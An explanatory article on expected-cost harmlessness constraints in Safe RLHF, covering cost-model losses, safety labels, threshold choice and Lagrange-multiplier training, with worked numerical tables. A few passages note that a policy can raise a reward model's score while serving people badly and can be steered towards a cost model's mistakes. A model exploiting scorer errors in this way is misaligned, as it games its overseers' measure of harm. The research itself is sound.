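# Expected-cost harmlessness constraints in the fine-tuning of language models

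## What an expected-cost constraint on harm is

An expected-cost constraint limits how harmful a language model's responses may be on average. Developers apply it during fine-tuning, when they adjust an already trained model to behave as they want. Another model scores the responses for harm, and developers train the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping the average score at or below a set limit. Most later work on the subject starts from *Safe RLHF* (2024), by Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University, who circulated a first version in 2023.

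*Safe RLHF* (2024) introduces its method with the example of a user who asks an assistant for help in becoming a serial killer. One answer refuses, on the ground that the assistant does not advise on illegal activities. The other starts to explain, with remarks on planning, patience and a strong mental state. Human judges should pick the explanation as the answer that does more of what the user wanted, and the refusal as the safer one. In the slides for their conference talk, the researchers label the refusal "Safe but Helpless" and the explanation "Unsafe but Helpful".

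Judges who give a single overall verdict on such a pair must each decide how much harm a given amount of help is worth, and they will decide differently. When Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers rank responses both ways, the workers agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, against 61.65% when they gave one combined preference. That gap is modest, and the better argument for separate scores is that they leave the trade-off open until training. A refusal to give three tips for staying healthy is as safe as the refusal to the would-be killer but much harder to justify, and a single score obscures that difference. With two scores, developers can cap harm and maximise helpfulness.

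### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train a model using human comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first take a model that only continues text and fine-tune it to answer questions. They then collect comparisons between responses and use them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Finally, they have the language model answer many prompts, score each answer with the reward model, and adjust the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training procedure became the template, OpenAI used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the last step.

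The reward model rests on an assumption about the judges, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry proposed in 1952. The probability that a judge prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a response that leads by two points has about an 88% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded comparisons as closely as possible.

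In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the policy, written π(y | x). It assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x, and answers by sampling one response from that distribution. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal on one try and a dangerous answer on the next. Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, partly because it behaved this way.

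The reward model only approximates human judgement, so training that raises its score without restraint tends to produce responses that score well but serve people badly. To guard against this, developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training, called the reference model (π_ref), and penalize the policy for drifting away from it. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence multiplied by a coefficient β. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own responses. If the policy makes a response ten times as probable as it was under the reference model, the logarithm is about 2.3. With β at 0.1, the value in Safe RLHF, the penalty for that response is about 0.23 points of reward. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

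Dai and colleagues ran their procedure three times, using the model from each round as the reference model for the next. The penalty thus limits drift within a round but does not tie the final model to Alpaca-7B.

### From every response to the average response

Reinforcement learning theory usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, in which an agent repeatedly observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more costs, each with its own limit. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those that keep each expected total cost within its limit.

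Fine-tuning a model on single answers needs little of this apparatus. The prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. The next prompt comes from a dataset regardless of what the model answered, so no new state follows. Lambert notes that researchers sometimes call such one-step tasks bandit problems. An article for readers with a statistical background that shares his book's title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), adds that many RLHF methods treat the prompts as independent of one another. The training code still handles a response token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), but the reward comes only at the end. Each response therefore has one reward and one cost, with nothing to add up over time. This setup does not account for harm that builds up over a long conversation. Dai and colleagues worked only with single-turn exchanges and left longer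 ones to future work.

They add a cost model C alongside the reward model R. They fit C to separate harmfulness comparisons and to safe/unsafe labels, so that a positive score means harmful and a negative score means harmless. They then write the training problem in two ways, where D is the distribution of training prompts and E denotes an average.

| | Per-response constraint | Expected-cost constraint |
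|---|---|---|
| Maximise | E[R(y, x)] | E[R(y, x)] |
| Subject to | C(y, x) ≤ 0 for every prompt x from D and every response y from π | E[C(y, x)] + d ≤ 0, with x drawn from D and y from π |
| One response with a cost above zero | Breaks the constraint | Allowed, if the average is low enough |
| Place in Safe RLHF | The stated goal | The problem that training tries to solve |

They move from the per-response constraint to the expected-cost constraint because guaranteeing safety for all potential responses to a prompt is "not straightforward using RL methods". Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, call the per-response problem hard to solve with neural networks, since the cost of every possible response would have to stay below zero. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback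 via Rectified Policy*, attribute the difficulty to the search for harmful responses. The possible responses to a prompt form a huge combinatorial space, and the cost function has no explicit form that an algorithm could use to find the harmful ones.

The KL penalty makes a per-response constraint even harder to satisfy. Du and colleagues give the known solution for the best policy under a reward and a KL penalty, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Because the exponential is never zero, any response that the reference model could produce keeps some probability for any finite penalty on its cost. If the reference model can produce even one response with a positive cost, such a policy can satisfy the per-response constraint, taken literally, only in the limit of an infinite penalty.

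An average cost is much easier to constrain than the cost of every response. RLHF already maximises an average over sampled responses, so the same samples can be used to estimate both the reward and the cost. Dai and colleagues make this point when they describe the new constraint as parallel in structure to the objective. In their slides, they call the expected-cost version a "Relaxed Constrained MDP Problem", but the constrained Markov decision process they define at the start of the paper already limits an expected cost. The per-response version is stricter than this standard form.

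How much protection the relaxation gives up depends partly on d. Peng and colleagues point out that when d is zero, every policy that meets the per-response constraint also meets the expected-cost constraint, but not the reverse, because very low costs on some responses can offset high costs on others. They call this safety compensation. A positive d requires the average cost to be at least d below zero. The threshold, −d, was 0 in the first round of Safe RLHF and −3 in the other two. The slides describe d as a way "to overshoot the constraint". In the paper, Dai and colleagues introduce it as a control on the probability of harmful responses, which is a stronger claim. Changing d shifts the average cost, and the effect on the probability of harm depends on how the costs are spread around that average.

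*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) still states the Safe RLHF problem as maximizing expected reward minus a KL penalty, subject to a limit τ on expected cost. Two of the newer methods it discusses replace the limit on average cost with a stricter condition.

### What the average runs over

Written out in full, the constrained quantity is a weighted sum:

E[C] = Σ_x D(x) Σ_y π(y | x) C(y, x).

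The expected cost weights each response's cost by the probability of its prompt times the probability that the policy gives that response to the prompt. A response that the policy gives once in a thousand tries on a prompt contributes a thousandth of its cost to that prompt's average.

The expected cost is an average over the prompts the researchers chose for training, and Dai and colleagues changed the mix from round to round. The first round had 5,318 prompts, of which 1,448 were unrelated to safety and 3,491 were safety-related prompts that the researchers counted as unsolved. By the third round, only 942 of the 5,550 prompts were unsolved. Another 2,471 were safety-related but solved, 636 came from red-teaming (deliberate attempts by the researchers to provoke harmful output), and 1,501 were unrelated to safety. A threshold of −3 therefore limits the average cost only on a particular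 mix of prompts. The same policy would have a different average cost on a mix with more attacks, or on the questions that users of a finished product send, and the constraint covers neither.

The constraint averages cost over responses that the policy itself samples at random during training, so a harmful text that annotators once labelled affects the average only if the policy would produce it. The average also depends on the sampling settings. Dai and colleagues drew two responses to each prompt at a temperature of 1.2, which flattens the model's probabilities so that unlikely words come up somewhat more often than the unadjusted probabilities imply. When they plotted the finished models' costs on their evaluation prompts, they used greedy search, which always takes the most probable next token and so gives one fixed response per prompt. The plots and the constraint therefore cover the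 same network under different settings, and neither gives the average cost under whatever settings a developer later picks for deployment.

The quantity being averaged is a learned score. Du and colleagues distinguish c*, the true harmfulness of a response, which nobody observes, from c, the cost model fitted to human comparisons. They state their constraint in terms of c*, while Dai and colleagues state theirs in terms of the cost model's output, the only one of the two that a training run can compute. Their evidence comes from a cost model and policies of seven billion parameters each, and it does not settle how the two quantities relate in larger systems.

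Even an accurate cost model would not measure harm in units that one can sensibly add up. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, σ(C) is the probability that a judge finds a response with cost C more harmful than an imaginary borderline response with a cost of zero. That probability is 99.3% at a cost of 5 and more than 99.99% at a cost of 10. The judge is nearly certain in both cases, and the fitting does not make a cost of 10 mean twice as much harm as a cost of 5, though it counts twice as much in the average. The annotators also compared only responses to the same prompt, so their rankings give no direct evidence on whether a cost of 5 means the same amount of harm in an answer about fraud as in one about weapons.

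A finished model may not meet the constraint even on these terms. During training, Dai and colleagues estimate the average cost from a moving average of the cost model's recent scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), which builds on their method, is motivated by the lack of any formal guarantee that the trained model satisfies the constraint.

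If the average cost is below the threshold, can the model still produce a severely harmful response in rare cases? How useful is the constraint if the cost model has scored some responses wrongly?

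## Training the cost model that scores harm

The expected-cost constraint limits a score from a neural network trained on crowdworkers' judgements of sample responses, so it can limit only what those judgements recorded.

### How the workers judged responses

Dai and colleagues hired their workers through a local data annotation firm. Of about 200 candidates, they kept the 70 who matched the researchers' answers on at least 90% of a test. The workers then judged responses in two stages, using a scheme the same group had devised for an earlier dataset, BeaverTails.

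In the first stage, a worker reads a prompt with one response and labels the pair safe or unsafe. The pair counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories: hate speech and offensive language; discrimination; violence; financial crime; privacy violations; drugs and weapons; unethical conduct short of violence, such as lying or cheating; sexually explicit content; controversial topics and politics; misinformation about ethics, laws and safety; terrorism and organised crime; self-harm; animal abuse; and child abuse. The cost model receives only the overall label, which does not record the category or severity of the risk, so a vulgar insult and instructions for a terrorist attack get the same label.

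In the second stage, workers saw two responses to the same prompt and ranked them separately for harmlessness and helpfulness. The researchers collected three to six different responses to each prompt and formed every possible pair, which gave three to fifteen pairs per prompt.

In early consultations with the annotation team, Dai and colleagues learned that workers struggled with the artificial separation between the two rankings. In response, they wrote two guides, one on the harm categories and one on how the rankings differ. They also checked at least 10% of every batch and accepted it only if they agreed with at least 90% of the sampled answers. When they had workers give a single combined preference instead, the approval rate dropped below 80%.

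That 90% is hard to reconcile with the workers' 66.53% agreement with one another on safety. Two people who each match the researchers on 90% of the same either/or questions must match each other on at least 80% of them. Perhaps the researchers approved any defensible ranking when a pair was close, or the check also covered the safety labels, which may be easier to get right than the rankings. The 66.53% figure is the better guide to how much the rankings would change with a different set of workers.

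### The loss, term by term

To turn these judgements into a score, Dai and colleagues took LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that Meta had trained to continue text, and replaced its final layer with one that outputs a single number. They then trained the network to minimise a loss, a measure of how badly its scores fit the workers' answers. For one pair of responses, let A be the response that the worker ranked as more harmful and B the other. Let s be +1 for a response with an unsafe label and −1 for one with a safe label. The loss for the pair is

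−log σ(C(A) − C(B)) − log σ(s_A · C(A)) − log σ(s_B · C(B)) + μ · (average of C(A)² and C(B)²).

The first term is the Bradley–Terry comparison loss also used to train the reward model, with "more harmful" in place of "preferred". It shrinks as A's score rises above B's. The next two terms use the safety labels, one response at a time, and shrink as each score moves to the correct side of zero.

Dai and colleagues derive the label terms by imagining, for each prompt, a response y₀ that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. Nobody has to write y₀, because the derivation uses only its cost. Each safety label then works as a comparison between A and y₀. A worker who labels A as harmful has in effect ranked it as more harmful than y₀, and under the Bradley–Terry assumption the probability of that ranking is σ(C(A) − 0), or σ(C(A)). A worker who labels A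 as harmless has ranked y₀ as more harmful, with probability σ(−C(A)). Since s is +1 for a harmful label and −1 for a harmless one, σ(s · C(A)) covers both cases.

The last term is a regulariser that pulls all scores towards zero. Without it, if the network confidently classifies a response as harmful, the score can keep growing, because −log σ(C) keeps falling as C rises and never reaches zero. Only the length of training and similar settings then stop the growth. Dai and colleagues set μ to 0 in the first round and 0.01 in the second and third, so a point of cost may mean something different in the first round than in the later two. The thresholds of 0 and −3 also apply to scores from separately trained cost models.

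The table shows the comparison and label terms for a pair in which A is labeled unsafe and B is labeled safe. Both scores are two points higher in the second column.

| Term | A scores 2, B scores −1 | A scores 4, B scores 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of A with B | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Label on A (unsafe) | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Label on B (safe) | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| Total | 0.49 | 1.38 |

Raising both scores does not change the comparison term. The total nearly triples because B, which a worker labelled safe, now has a positive cost.

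### Why the constraint needs the safety labels

Suppose that a developer trains the cost model on comparisons alone. The loss then depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant b(x) to every score for prompt x changes none of those differences, and the constant can vary from one prompt to the next. The average that the constraint limits does change:

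E[C(y, x) + b(x)] = E[C(y, x)] + E[b(x)].

Workers' comparisons alone can't determine whether a policy's average cost is at most zero, because adding the same number to every response's cost fits the comparisons equally well. For example, a policy with an average cost of −3 under one cost model has an average cost of 2 under another that gives every response five more points. The policy meets a threshold of zero under the first model and violates it under the second.

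The constant affects the policy only by changing where the multiplier λ settles. During training, λ sets the weight of the cost against the reward, rising while the average cost is above the threshold and falling while it is below. For any fixed λ, the best policy under a KL penalty scores responses by R − λC. Adding b(x) to the cost multiplies the weight of every response to prompt x by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. If the constant is large and positive, λ climbs, and the policy loses helpfulness trying to meet a limit that may be out of reach. If it is large and negative, the policy meets the limit from the start, λ shrinks towards zero, and training optimises little besides helpfulness. Dai and colleagues make the related point that, without the safety labels and the updates to λ, their own method reduces to adding reward and cost at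 a fixed ratio.

The label terms set the zero point of the cost scale at the boundary between safe and unsafe responses for every prompt, to the extent that the workers applied the 14 categories consistently.

At least one later method, HC-RLHF, trains its cost model on the pairwise loss alone, without the labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* justifies this on the ground that the label terms "artificially inflate" the costs of harmful responses and deflate those of harmless ones. The label terms do push the two groups apart. But HC-RLHF still uses zero as the line between harmless and harmful, both in its plots and when its cost model classifies 97% to 99% of its trained models' responses as safe. Adding a constant to every cost would change these percentages without changing how well the cost model fits the comparisons.

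HC-RLHF also tries thresholds of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12 on a three-billion-parameter model, with one run per threshold. The comparison method, Safe RLHF, misses its target at −9 and −12. These results show how far each method can lower the average score from that cost model, but not which threshold would correspond to an acceptable level of harm.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, introduce RAD, a method that compares the whole range of the policy's costs with the reference model's. They say they model cost as in Safe RLHF, but the only loss they name is the pairwise one. They set the threshold for their Safe RLHF baseline at −10 because they had observed an average cost of about 0 for the reference model and wanted a ten-point improvement.

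Setting the threshold relative to the reference model's average cost is a sound way to handle a cost scale with no fixed zero. The policy and the reference model answer prompts from the same distribution, so adding a constant b(x) to the costs for each prompt x shifts both averages by E[b(x)] and leaves their difference unchanged. RAD's own constraint is not fully protected from such shifts, because it pools the costs from all prompts before comparing the two sets level by level. Constants that differ between prompts can reorder the pooled costs and change that comparison.

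Unlike the Safe RLHF constraint, a threshold measured from the reference model requires the policy to be ten points less harmful on average than the model that training began with. If that model is very harmful, the policy may meet this requirement and still be harmful. In the experiments of Chittepu and colleagues, the cost model classified only 55% of the reference model's responses as safe, and even that percentage depends on where the cost scale's zero is set.

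A regulariser that penalises squared scores would set the constant without any labels, but it would put zero in the wrong place. Of the constants that fit the comparisons equally well, it would choose the one that makes the scores for each prompt average zero. Zero would then mark the typical response that workers saw for that prompt. If every response were harmful, the mildest ones would get negative costs and count as safe.

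### What a high cost means

Even with a fixed zero point, the cost reflects how many workers would call a response harmful, not how much damage it would do. An obvious minor harm can therefore score higher than a serious but disputed one.

In an invented example, one response contains a vulgar insult, and 97% of workers would label it unsafe. Leaving aside the other terms of the loss, its best-fitting score is log(0.97/0.03), or about 3.5. Another response explains how two common medicines interact at high doses, which a carer may need to know but someone planning suicide may misuse. If 60% of workers would label it unsafe, its best-fitting score is log(0.60/0.40), or about 0.4. The insult is an unmistakable but minor harm, yet its cost is more than eight times that of an answer that could contribute to a death. If all the responses are equally probable, a policy lowers its average cost more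 by no longer giving the insult than by no longer giving eight such medical answers.

Severity can still enter the labels indirectly. Workers who are cautious about grave subjects will label more of the doubtful cases unsafe, which raises the scores of those cases. The rankings may also add some information about severity, since a worker may rank the graver of two responses as more harmful. But workers rank only responses to the same prompt, so they never compare the insult with the medical answer. Even within a prompt, the gap between two scores reflects how many workers agree on the order. If 95% of them find one mild insult slightly worse than another, the best-fitting gap is about 2.9 points.

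Severity grades would capture information that yes-or-no labels leave out, but a developer would then have to decide how much worse each grade is than the one below. Binary labels also involve such a choice, since they treat all harms as equally severe.

### How accurate the cost models were

Dai and colleagues trained a new cost model in each of their three rounds and tested it on pairs held back from that round's data. They measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gave the higher score to the response that the worker ranked as more harmful, and classification accuracy, the share of responses whose score had a sign that matched the worker's label. They also trained a fourth, "unified" cost model on balanced data from all three rounds and used it to compare the finished policies.

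| Cost model | Ranking accuracy | Safe/unsafe classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 74.47% | 95.62% |
| Round 2 | 76.07% | 84.54% |
| Round 3 | 74.17% | 85.88% |
| Unified | 70.44% | 85.83% |

The cost models get about one ranking in four wrong, but disagreement among the workers limits how well any model could do. Suppose that each worker sides with the majority on a given pair with probability p. Two workers then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so an agreement rate of 66.53% implies a p of about 79%. A model that always predicted the majority's ranking would match an individual worker only about 79% of the time, and less often if some pairs are harder than others. If the test rankings are as noisy as that, the cost models are close to the highest accuracy possible, and most of their ranking errors reflect disagreement among people and would remain even with more training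 data of the same kind.

Classification accuracy matters more for the constraint, because it tests the zero point. It fell by about 11 percentage points after the first round. The cause is uncertain because several things changed at once, including the regulariser, but the most likely explanation is that the later test data were harder. They included the red-teaming prompts, and the responses came from policies that had already learned to avoid plainly harmful answers.

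In red-teaming, a researcher asked the first-round policy about the ideal murder weapon, and it refused to answer but then discussed concealed knives and semi-automatic guns. Such refusals are difficult to classify, and a policy will produce more of them as it learns to refuse. If this explanation is right, the cost model becomes less reliable on a kind of response that the policy gives increasingly often.

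The 85% accuracy that Dai and colleagues report also combines two kinds of error. Giving a harmless response a positive cost makes the policy needlessly cautious, while giving a harmful response a negative cost lowers the average and helps to satisfy the constraint. They also measured accuracy on a fixed set of responses, but training keeps changing the policy's responses and can steer it towards the cost model's mistakes.

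### Training on labels alone

A developer could drop the rankings instead of the labels and train an ordinary classifier to separate harmful from harmless responses. Dai and colleagues tested this by training a policy with the raw output of a safety classifier as its cost and having GPT-4 compare its answers with those of Alpaca-7B. They describe the classifier as "significantly inferior" to their own cost model at improving harmlessness. They attribute this to the rankings, which they say provide a direction for improvement, while the labels make it possible to adjust the balance with helpfulness. This is consistent with the classifier's loss, which doesn't directly train it to recognize which of two harmful responses is worse. However, the evidence is one experiment on a seven-billion-parameter model, judged by another language model.

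In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) instead train their cost model on labels only. They argue that the rankings force the cost model to separate two harmless responses and can push the less safe one above zero. A prompt with k responses has k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels, so they conclude that the comparisons outweigh the labels more and more as k grows. They say five responses are enough to push a harmless response above zero.

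Pandit and colleagues' count does not match the loss that Dai and colleagues published, in which every pair carries the labels of both its responses. Suppose five responses to one prompt are all labelled safe and all start with a score of zero. The one that workers rank as most harmful appears in four pairs. Initially, each comparison pushes its score up with a strength of ½ and each of the four copies of its label pushes it down with the same strength, so the pushes cancel. Meanwhile, the scores of the other four responses fall, which weakens the upward push, and the most harmful response also ends up below zero. If the loss counted each label only once, the upward push of 2 would overcome a downward push of ½ and the score would start to rise above zero, as Pandit and colleagues fear. Their objection therefore applies to an implementation that counts labels once per response. It does not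 explain the misclassifications that Dai and colleagues measured, which must come from noisy judgements or the network's limits.

Pandit and colleagues also say that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to keywords more than to meaning. In one of their examples, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the response says only that this takes a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith or waiting. Safe RLHF's cost model scores the response 0.80, on the unsafe side, and theirs scores it 0.05. In the other example, a user wants sensitive information from government databases, and the response is a refusal on the grounds that social engineering (tricking people into giving up secrets) is dangerous and unethical. Safe RLHF's model scores it 0.70, and theirs scores it 0.35.

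Both mistakes are real but small. If 0.80 is a raw cost, it corresponds to a 69% probability that a judge would find the response worse than the imaginary borderline one. If it is already a probability, the raw cost is about 1.4. Either way, the response is only moderately over the line. In both examples, a harmless response gets too high a score. It is more dangerous for the constraint when a harmful response contains no alarming words and gets a negative cost. Pandit and colleagues say that this happens too, but these examples do not show it.

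Their own cost model starts from LLaMA-2-7B-chat, which Meta had already trained to hold safe conversations. They retrain its last six layers and add an output layer that gives a probability of harm. They label a response unsafe if it contains information that could help someone do harm, whatever the user's stated purpose. A realistic account of lock-picking for the novelist would probably count as unsafe.

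Using probabilities as costs makes the constraint easier to interpret. If the probabilities are accurate, their average over the policy's responses is the expected share of harmful ones, so a threshold of 0.05 allows about one harmful response in twenty. But all clearly harmful responses score close to 1, so an insult counts almost as much as instructions for terrorism, and replacing a terrible answer with a merely bad one barely lowers the cost.

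Pandit and colleagues report that their cost model agrees with human safety judgements about 92% of the time. It scores between 0.91 and 0.96 on XSTest, a benchmark that tests whether a system mistakes harmless requests for dangerous ones. They also report that it is about eight times as efficient as Safe RLHF's cost model at identifying unsafe responses, though on a dataset they assembled themselves. These figures support the claim that their cost model is better on their kind of data, but they do not show why. The two cost models differ in their starting network, training examples and labelling rule as well as their loss, and a network that Meta had already trained for safe conversation may handle alarming words better before any further training.

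Human evaluators who compared the finished policies preferred the new one about 60% of the time. But Pandit and colleagues had also replaced the adjustable λ with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the threshold, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the scorer.

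## Setting the threshold and training with a Lagrange multiplier

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy to raise a single score and has no direct way to keep a second score under a limit. Dai and colleagues therefore subtract the cost, weighted by the Lagrange multiplier λ, from the reward and adjust λ until the average cost reaches the threshold.

### The min-max form

Write J_R for the policy's average reward and J_C for its average cost plus d, so that the constraint reads J_C ≤ 0. The problem to solve is then

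min over policies, max over λ ≥ 0, of [−J_R + λ · J_C].

The maximisation over λ enforces the constraint. If a policy's average cost is above the threshold, J_C is positive, and the bracket grows without bound as λ grows. If the average cost is below the threshold, J_C is negative, so the best λ is zero and only the helpfulness term, −J_R, remains. The minimum over policies is therefore the most helpful policy that meets the threshold.

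Taking that maximum literally would not work in training, because λ would jump between zero and infinity. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this "bang-bang" switching and notes that it occurs even when the cost estimate is exact. The usual remedy is to change λ a little at a time. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the standard routine as alternating between improving the policy somewhat for the current λ and moving λ in the direction of the violation.

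### One training step

Each training step starts with a batch of prompts. The policy generates two responses to each prompt, with the prompt and response together limited to 512 tokens. The reward model and the cost model each score every finished response, and each score is assigned to the response's last token. Every token also receives its share of the KL penalty.

The training code then has to work out which tokens deserve credit or blame. For each token it estimates an advantage, which is how much better the response turned out than one would have expected at that point. It does this separately for reward and cost, which gives A_R and A_C, and combines them as

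(A_R − λ · A_C) / (1 + λ).

Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the size of the update steady as λ changes. When λ is 1, reward and cost each have half the weight, and when λ is 3, cost has three quarters.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI also used for InstructGPT, uses these advantages to update the policy. It raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. Safe RLHF sets the clip to 0.1, so once a token with a positive advantage has become 10% more probable than it was when the response was generated, raising its probability further does not increase the objective. PPO limits the change in this way because the advantages describe the policy that generated the responses and become unreliable as the policy changes.

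As printed, the equations of Dai and colleagues clip reward and cost separately. Because cost enters the loss with the opposite sign, the clip doesn't limit how far training on one batch can reduce a costly token's probability, and it provides no correction once that probability has risen by more than 10%. Combining the reward and cost advantages before clipping avoids both problems.

The policy's loss also includes a supervised term that keeps the model good at reproducing the answers in the Alpaca dataset, on which Alpaca-7B was fine-tuned. After the policy update, the code updates λ from the moving average of recent costs. Researchers call this procedure PPO-Lagrangian. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes its appeal to convenience, since it needs only small changes to existing PPO code.

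### How λ moves

The update rule is

ln λ(next) = ln λ + α · λ · (average cost + d),

where α is a step size. Suppose that λ is 1, α is 0.04 and the threshold is −3, so that d is 3. The average cost is +6 for two updates and then falls to −5.

| Update | λ before | Average cost | Average cost + d | Change in ln λ | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | +6 | +9 | +0.36 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 1.43 | +6 | +9 | +0.52 | 2.40 |
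| 3 | 2.40 | −5 | −2 | −0.19 | 1.98 |

An average cost of +6 is an exaggeration to make the steps visible. Alpaca-7B's responses fell almost evenly on either side of zero.

Updating ln λ keeps λ positive, but it also makes each change in ln λ proportional to λ, so a small λ recovers slowly. If λ has fallen to 0.05 and the average cost jumps to +6, the next update raises λ by less than 2%, and λ needs more than 50 updates at that cost to get back to 1. Meanwhile, the policy trains almost entirely for helpfulness while producing harmful responses. The more common rule adds α · (average cost + d) directly to λ and resets any negative result to zero. With the same numbers, this rule would raise λ from 0.05 to above 1 in three updates.

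A large λ has the opposite problem. If the average cost stayed at +6 in the example, λ would reach 5.7 at the third update and about 44 at the fourth. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the policy updates from growing with λ, but at that point the reward has almost no influence on them, and λ takes time to come down again.

Capping λ is a simple way to guard against training collapse. In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) apply the method to seven-billion-parameter models that read images as well as text, and report that plain λ updates could cause such a collapse. They use the additive rule with a cap on λ. In their run, the untrained model exceeded the threshold, and λ rose quickly to the cap and stayed there while the share of unsafe responses fell. λ then oscillated while the cost stayed near the threshold, and finally declined to zero.

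This kind of oscillation arises because the ordinary λ update responds to the accumulated sum of past errors. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, compare it to integral control in control engineering. When the average cost gets back to the threshold, λ still reflects all the earlier violations and keeps pushing the cost down. In the third row of the table, the average cost is already two points below the threshold, but λ is still almost twice its starting value. After a long stretch of low costs, λ has shrunk, and the cost can climb well past the threshold before λ catches up.

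Stooke and colleagues add two terms to the rule for updating λ, one responding to the current violation and the other to how fast the cost is changing. They report less oscillation and overshoot, though they tested on simulated control tasks, not language models. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a benchmark for reinforcement learning under safety constraints, notes that a high step size for λ produces large oscillations, while a low one slows convergence. A high starting value for λ makes early behaviour safer but can interfere with the task.

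### The ideal policy for a fixed λ

To see where this process should end up, hold λ fixed and ask which policy is best. For one prompt, the training objective including the KL penalty is

Σ π(y) · [R(y) − λC(y) − β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))],

and the probabilities π(y) must sum to one. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one response to another cannot raise the total, so each response must have the same marginal value. That value is the derivative of the sum with respect to π(y):

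R(y) − λC(y) − β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − β = a constant.

Solving for π(y) gives the exponential form again, now with R − λC as the score:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp((R(y, x) − λC(y, x)) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to one. The threshold does not appear in the formula. It affects the policy only by determining which λ training settles on.

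Suppose the reference model responds to a prompt with either a refusal (reward 0, cost −2) or a dangerous answer (reward 3, cost 2), each half the time. With β set to 1 to keep the numbers readable, the ideal policies are as follows.

| λ | R − λC, refusal | R − λC, dangerous answer | Share of dangerous answers | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 95.3% | 1.81 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 73.1% | 0.92 |
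| 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50.0% | 0.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 26.9% | −0.92 |
| 2 | 4 | −1 | 0.7% | −1.97 |

A threshold of 0 leads to λ = 0.75, and the policy still gives the dangerous answer half the time. A threshold of −1.5 leads to a λ of about 1.24, and the policy gives the dangerous answer one time in eight.

*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in general, the average cost falls as λ rises, at a rate equal to the variance of the cost across responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β. There is exactly one best value of λ if some policy keeps the average cost strictly below the threshold and costs vary between responses to the same prompt. If a developer knew this value in advance, unconstrained training on R − λC would give the same policy as the constrained problem.

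At convergence, Safe RLHF is therefore equivalent to a fixed-weight penalty. Updating λ is a way to find the weight that brings the average cost to the threshold. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls λ "a learned price of constraint violation". For example, if λ settles at 2, lowering the threshold by 0.1 points reduces the objective (average reward minus the KL penalty) by about 0.2 points.

If the policy that is best for reward alone already meets the threshold, the constraint has slack and the best λ is zero. But λ falling to zero during a run does not prove that the constraint has slack, because λ also falls while the policy is temporarily below the threshold. If training on reward alone would push the policy back over the threshold, λ would eventually rise again, but the run can end before that happens. The decline to zero that Ji and colleagues observed could have happened in either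 case.

### What the implementation changes

Dai and colleagues split the KL penalty in two. They subtract half of it from the reward and add the other half to the cost, with β/2 as the coefficient in each case. When the code combines the two as reward minus λ times cost, the halves add up to

β/2 + λ · β/2 = β(1 + λ)/2.

Dividing everything by 1 + λ changes the size of the update but not the balance between the terms, so the effective KL coefficient is β(1 + λ)/2. With β at 0.1, it is 0.05 when λ is near zero, 0.1 when λ is 1 and 0.2 when λ is 3. A policy that breaks the limit is held closer to the reference model than one that meets it, which can work against the constraint if the reference model is harmful.

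The exponent in the ideal policy accordingly becomes 2(R − λC) / (β(1 + λ)), which approaches −2C/β as λ grows. Even an infinite λ therefore reduces the probability of a harmful response by only a finite factor. Still, at β = 0.1, a response with a cost of 1 would become about e^20, or nearly 500 million, times less probable relative to a response with a cost of zero.

Real training runs come nowhere near such numbers. Three or four passes through about 5,500 prompts, with every update clipped, cannot move a seven-billion-parameter network to the ideal policy. The formula gives the direction of training, but the final policy also depends on when the developers stop.

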